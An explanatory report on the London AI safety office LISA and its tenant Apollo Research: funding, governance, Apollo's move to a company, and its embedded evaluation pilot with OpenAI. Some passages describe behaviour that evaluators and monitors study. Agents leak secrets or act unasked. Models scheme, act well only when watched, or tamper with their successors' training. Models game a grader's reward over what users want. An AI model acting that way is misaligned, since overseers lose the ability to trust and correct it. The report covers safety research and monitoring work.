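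LISA moved to 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street, which is now its address with the Charity Commission. It probably moved in spring 2024, since it gave up its registered office in Whitechapel that March. Apollo was still a resident in early 2025.

LISA also became a more formal organisation. It adopted new governing articles in July 2024, amended them, and then registered as a charity in January 2025. Its charitable purposes are to advance education in AI safety, including research, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI.

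Soon afterwards LISA advertised for its first chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, with applications due by 24 February. Two directors had run it until then, Mike Brozowski for operations and James Fox for research. The new chief executive would lead five full-time staff, find new donors and sources of income, and maintain LISA's reputation as a leading home for AI safety research. LISA wanted someone who had raised money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These changes may have mattered to the March 2025 grant as much as anything a tenant did, since a registered charity with trustees is a safer recipient for a large sum.

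### Other explanations for LISA's growth

MATS is more likely than Apollo to have made LISA possible. By April 2023, before Apollo launched, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $700,000 for MATS's London operation, roughly three times its first grant to LISA. Apollo therefore cannot be the reason Open Philanthropy wanted an AI safety office in London.

MATS also brought research prestige. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises an interpretability paper by Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, two of his MATS scholars who worked from the office. He writes that he was glad "LISA existed to host them".

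The other training programmes at LISA also grew in number over this period. The February 2024 announcement named MATS and ARENA. A year later LISA was also hosting Pivotal Research, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS Fellowship and Catalyze Impact, along with individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. This growth fits Open Philanthropy's "capacity building" label more closely than Apollo's research does. Some of the programmes may have chosen LISA partly because Apollo could supervise or hire their participants, but the other programmes there were also a reason to come.

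The government's interest in AI safety would have helped LISA even without Apollo, because it gave researchers a reason to visit London and officials a reason to meet them. One policy worker who read LISA's announcement had lost whole days travelling between meetings in four or five places, and welcomed the prospect of holding them in one. Apollo's partnership with UK AISI added to this attraction, though the institute would have been in London anyway.

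By its own account, LISA also had little direct competition. The nearest alternative was LEAH, an office run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that supports effective altruism and AI safety groups. Joe Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, said that most of LEAH's users came as individuals and that it covered more than AI safety, whereas LISA hosted organisations and training programmes. Young research organisations that wanted to work alongside others in AI safety therefore had few alternatives to LISA, with or without Apollo there.

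Open Philanthropy funded shared offices without Apollo. In *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London*, it recommended £1,256,600 for LEAH, effective altruism groups and several AI safety projects, including LASR Labs. That is almost the same as LISA's March 2025 grant, though it had to cover more activities. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page records another $280,000 for FAR Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley, which is slightly more than LISA's first grant. FAR Labs is a weaker comparison because FAR AI, an established research organisation, runs it. LEAH had no equivalent, and its funding suggests that LISA could have won substantial support without a tenant as well known as Apollo.

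## How Apollo outgrew the role of young tenant, 2025 to 2026

LISA designed its office for small organisations that lacked recruits, administrative support and recognition. By 2026 Apollo had its own company, investors and an office in California, and needed much less help with these. It still seems to have stayed in LISA's building.

The evaluations team gives a rough idea of how much Apollo had grown. It had two people in August 2023. In a job advertisement open until 31 October 2025, Apollo named eleven members, not far short of the 15 full-time equivalents the whole organisation had in May 2024.

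### From sponsored project to company

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to keep up. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

At its launch, Apollo had raised the possibility of this change in legal form, and it says it was open about this with its philanthropic funders. Its attitude to payment changed more. In 2023 it preferred donations to audit fees. By November 2025, it was arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it generally asked the organisations it worked for to pay market rates.

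Apollo published some of its rules for managing conflicts of interest. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

These rules cover the most obvious conflicts, but a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can still hire someone else next time. Few companies build the most advanced models, so Apollo could not easily replace a lost client. Apollo also wants to sell its new monitoring product first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which may include companies whose models it tests.

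As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of the new company's three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. If the board grows to six, it will have a second mission director. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024. Apollo did not mention a veto, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him, but it said it was still working on further safeguards.

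The company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price assessed by an outside valuation firm. This compensated the non-profit for work that donors had funded. Apollo had not decided what to do with the non-profit, but planned to spend its remaining money on the same mission, for example by supporting the wider evaluations field.

The venture capital firm 50Y led a seed round to pay for Apollo's product development. Apollo still expected philanthropy to fund part of its governance work and research. LISA had become a charity. A charity can rent rooms to a company but would find it harder to justify subsidising one backed by venture capital.

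### A product and two American offices

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. These agents can leak passwords or do things nobody asked them to do. In May 2026 Apollo Research described two versions, Watcher Live, which follows agents as they work and blocks or redirects them when they misbehave, and Watcher Analyze, which helps security teams study current and past activity. A separate research group develops monitoring methods and improves them using what the product team learns from customers.

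In December 2026, Apollo claimed on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, each month. The figure comes from advertising and does not show how much money Watcher makes, but the product gives Apollo a possible source of income besides grants and evaluation contracts.

By May 2026 Apollo also had three people in a San Francisco office, and it wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. LISA had justified its London office partly by pointing to researchers who could not or would not move to California. Apollo was now offering to sponsor visas and transfer staff to San Francisco.

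Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June, citing growing interest from the American government. That September, Hobbhahn testified to the Senate about scheming. But Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists only the San Francisco opening in its milestones for 2026, so the Washington office may have opened late or not at all. Most staff are in London or San Francisco, according to Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*.

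### The end of the interpretability team

Interpretability was half of Apollo Research's original plan, but by May 2026 Apollo described only three areas of work: scheming, monitoring and governance. Two years earlier, it had intended to continue fundamental interpretability research and was starting to explore tests for deception that examine a model's internals. A later project tried to break a network into parts by studying its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than its activations. Apollo still lists the paper from that project among its publications, but by autumn 2025 it was telling applicants for its evaluations team that it was "not hiring for interpretability roles".

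Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had all signed the 2023 launch plan, moved to Goodfire, an American interpretability company. There they published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a successor to the parameter method, in June 2025. It is unclear whether their departure ended Apollo's team or followed a decision to close it. The mostly negative results of Apollo's earlier method and the demand for evaluations may have contributed.

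The change ended LISA's best-documented research link with Apollo, Sharkey's work with MATS scholars. It also removed the part of Apollo that best fitted how LISA describes itself, as a place for fundamental research.

Apollo's newer work on scheming partly restores that fit. In 2026 it made evaluations its second priority, because testing today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It turned mainly to studying whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

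To answer them, Apollo is studying what happens when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, on longer tasks. It suspects that this could encourage subtle deception and rule-breaking. It is also concerned that models may learn to behave well only when they think someone is checking. This research is more fundamental than testing one model before its release, but much of it depends on access to AI companies' training, which LISA cannot provide.

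### The same building with different neighbours

In an autumn 2025 advertisement, Apollo said its London office was in a building shared with LISA. In August 2026, LASR Labs advertised its next programme and described LISA as a hub for researchers from organisations such as Apollo, IAPS, Tarbell, ARENA and Pivotal. LASR was recruiting, so it had a reason to name impressive neighbours, but it works there and probably knows who else does.

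IAPS is an AI policy think tank, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI. In an earlier call for its summer 2026 programme, LASR Labs named Apollo, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and Pivotal. Both lists give only examples, so BlueDot may still have been there in August. Of the five residents LISA announced in February 2024, only Apollo and ARENA appear in the August list.

Apollo seems to have little formal say in how LISA is run. None of the six trustees listed by the Charity Commission is known to work for Apollo, and the chair, Charles Ciumei, is a senior barrister. It is unclear whether the advisory board that Hobbhahn joined still exists.

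The training programmes still give Apollo a practical reason to stay close to LISA. Apollo offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor and speak at AI safety fellowships, several of which run from there.

### Confidential work in an open building

An evaluator that tests unreleased models has to keep other companies' secrets. In a hiring post from around the end of 2025, Apollo Research said its evaluations engineers would test models from the major AI companies every couple of weeks. The information they handle could reveal how a company trains its models or what it is about to release.

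Apollo tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical (the principle of least privilege). Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify lowering it. Apollo also uses physical security, access controls and activity logs. In November 2025 it was working towards certification under ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, international standards for managing information security and AI, and preparing for a SOC 2 Type II audit, which checks whether security controls work over a period of months. By November 2026 Apollo listed Rusheb Shah, the former ARENA participant, under "Infrastructure & Security".

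LISA, meanwhile, exists to bring people together. Membership requires approval, but LISA also holds talks and social events, including a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill that attracted more than 120 registrations. Having journalists and policy researchers nearby may be useful for Apollo's governance team, but it is awkward for staff testing a secret model. Apollo's staff must now be more careful about what they discuss over the shared meals that Hobbhahn had praised.

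Apollo could meet much of the need for confidentiality with locked rooms and separate computer networks. It was a LISA resident when it tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024, and OpenAI continued to work with it afterwards. So confidentiality doesn't have to force Apollo out of a shared building, though it probably reduces the benefit of being in one.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

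Some of Apollo's most sensitive work is now moving into an AI company. In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work within the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo argued for this in September 2026 in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, writing that until recently outside evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

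Apollo argued that this was too late, because companies often use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could run without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that it said arose much too early in development for final testing to have caught.

Many risks also depend on the company using the model. For example, evaluators need to know whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model, and how staff respond when they see something worrying. They cannot learn either by testing the model alone.

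Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. In a summary on its *All Governances Papers*, Apollo gives this as a reason for outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internals. It reached much the same conclusion in 2023, but it no longer has an interpretability team to study those internals.

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo welcomed the promise but warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would test and report on publicly.

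Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would spend four months inside the company, under "scoped rules of access". They would look for signs that models were trying to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The pilot had four questions:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
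- whether evaluations can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users asked for or OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. Evaluators need access to models during training to watch this trend develop.

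OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which had hired Apollo's former interpretability researchers. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, agreed to work on site for six weeks and review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The terms soon attracted criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but he also thought it fell short of Altman's pledge.

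Apollo complained too in early December, when its head of research, Alexander Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The restrictions could prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect this behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

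If Meinke is right, the pilot could still find evidence of subversion in one part of training, which would matter whatever happened elsewhere. But finding none would offer little reassurance about other models, other stages of training or OpenAI's internal use of its systems.

Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and called this an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint, less than three weeks after the announcement, suggests that Apollo will criticise a company it depends on for access, which is more reassuring about its independence than its written rules are.

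### LISA's lease at King's Cross

LISA was also outgrowing its office. It has agreed to lease 82,000 square feet on a new campus at King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). La Vie Zine is mainly a travel site, but the article appears to come from Bisnow, a property news service. It quotes LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, and names the law firm that advised on the deal.

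LISA will take six floors of The Reflector and expects to move in during 2027. At a fairly generous 150 square feet per person, the floors would hold about 550 people, compared with the 120 researchers in LISA's 2024 budget. The space is almost as large as the 89,000 square feet OpenAI agreed to take nearby.

Bar said the new office would have room for existing AI safety organisations and "for the ones that do not exist yet". Apollo has not said publicly whether it will move too. Hobbhahn had earlier told LISA that Apollo meant to stay through any move, but at that time Apollo had no investors, product or second office. Because the floors still need fitting out, LISA may have time to add secure rooms for tenants that handle confidential models.
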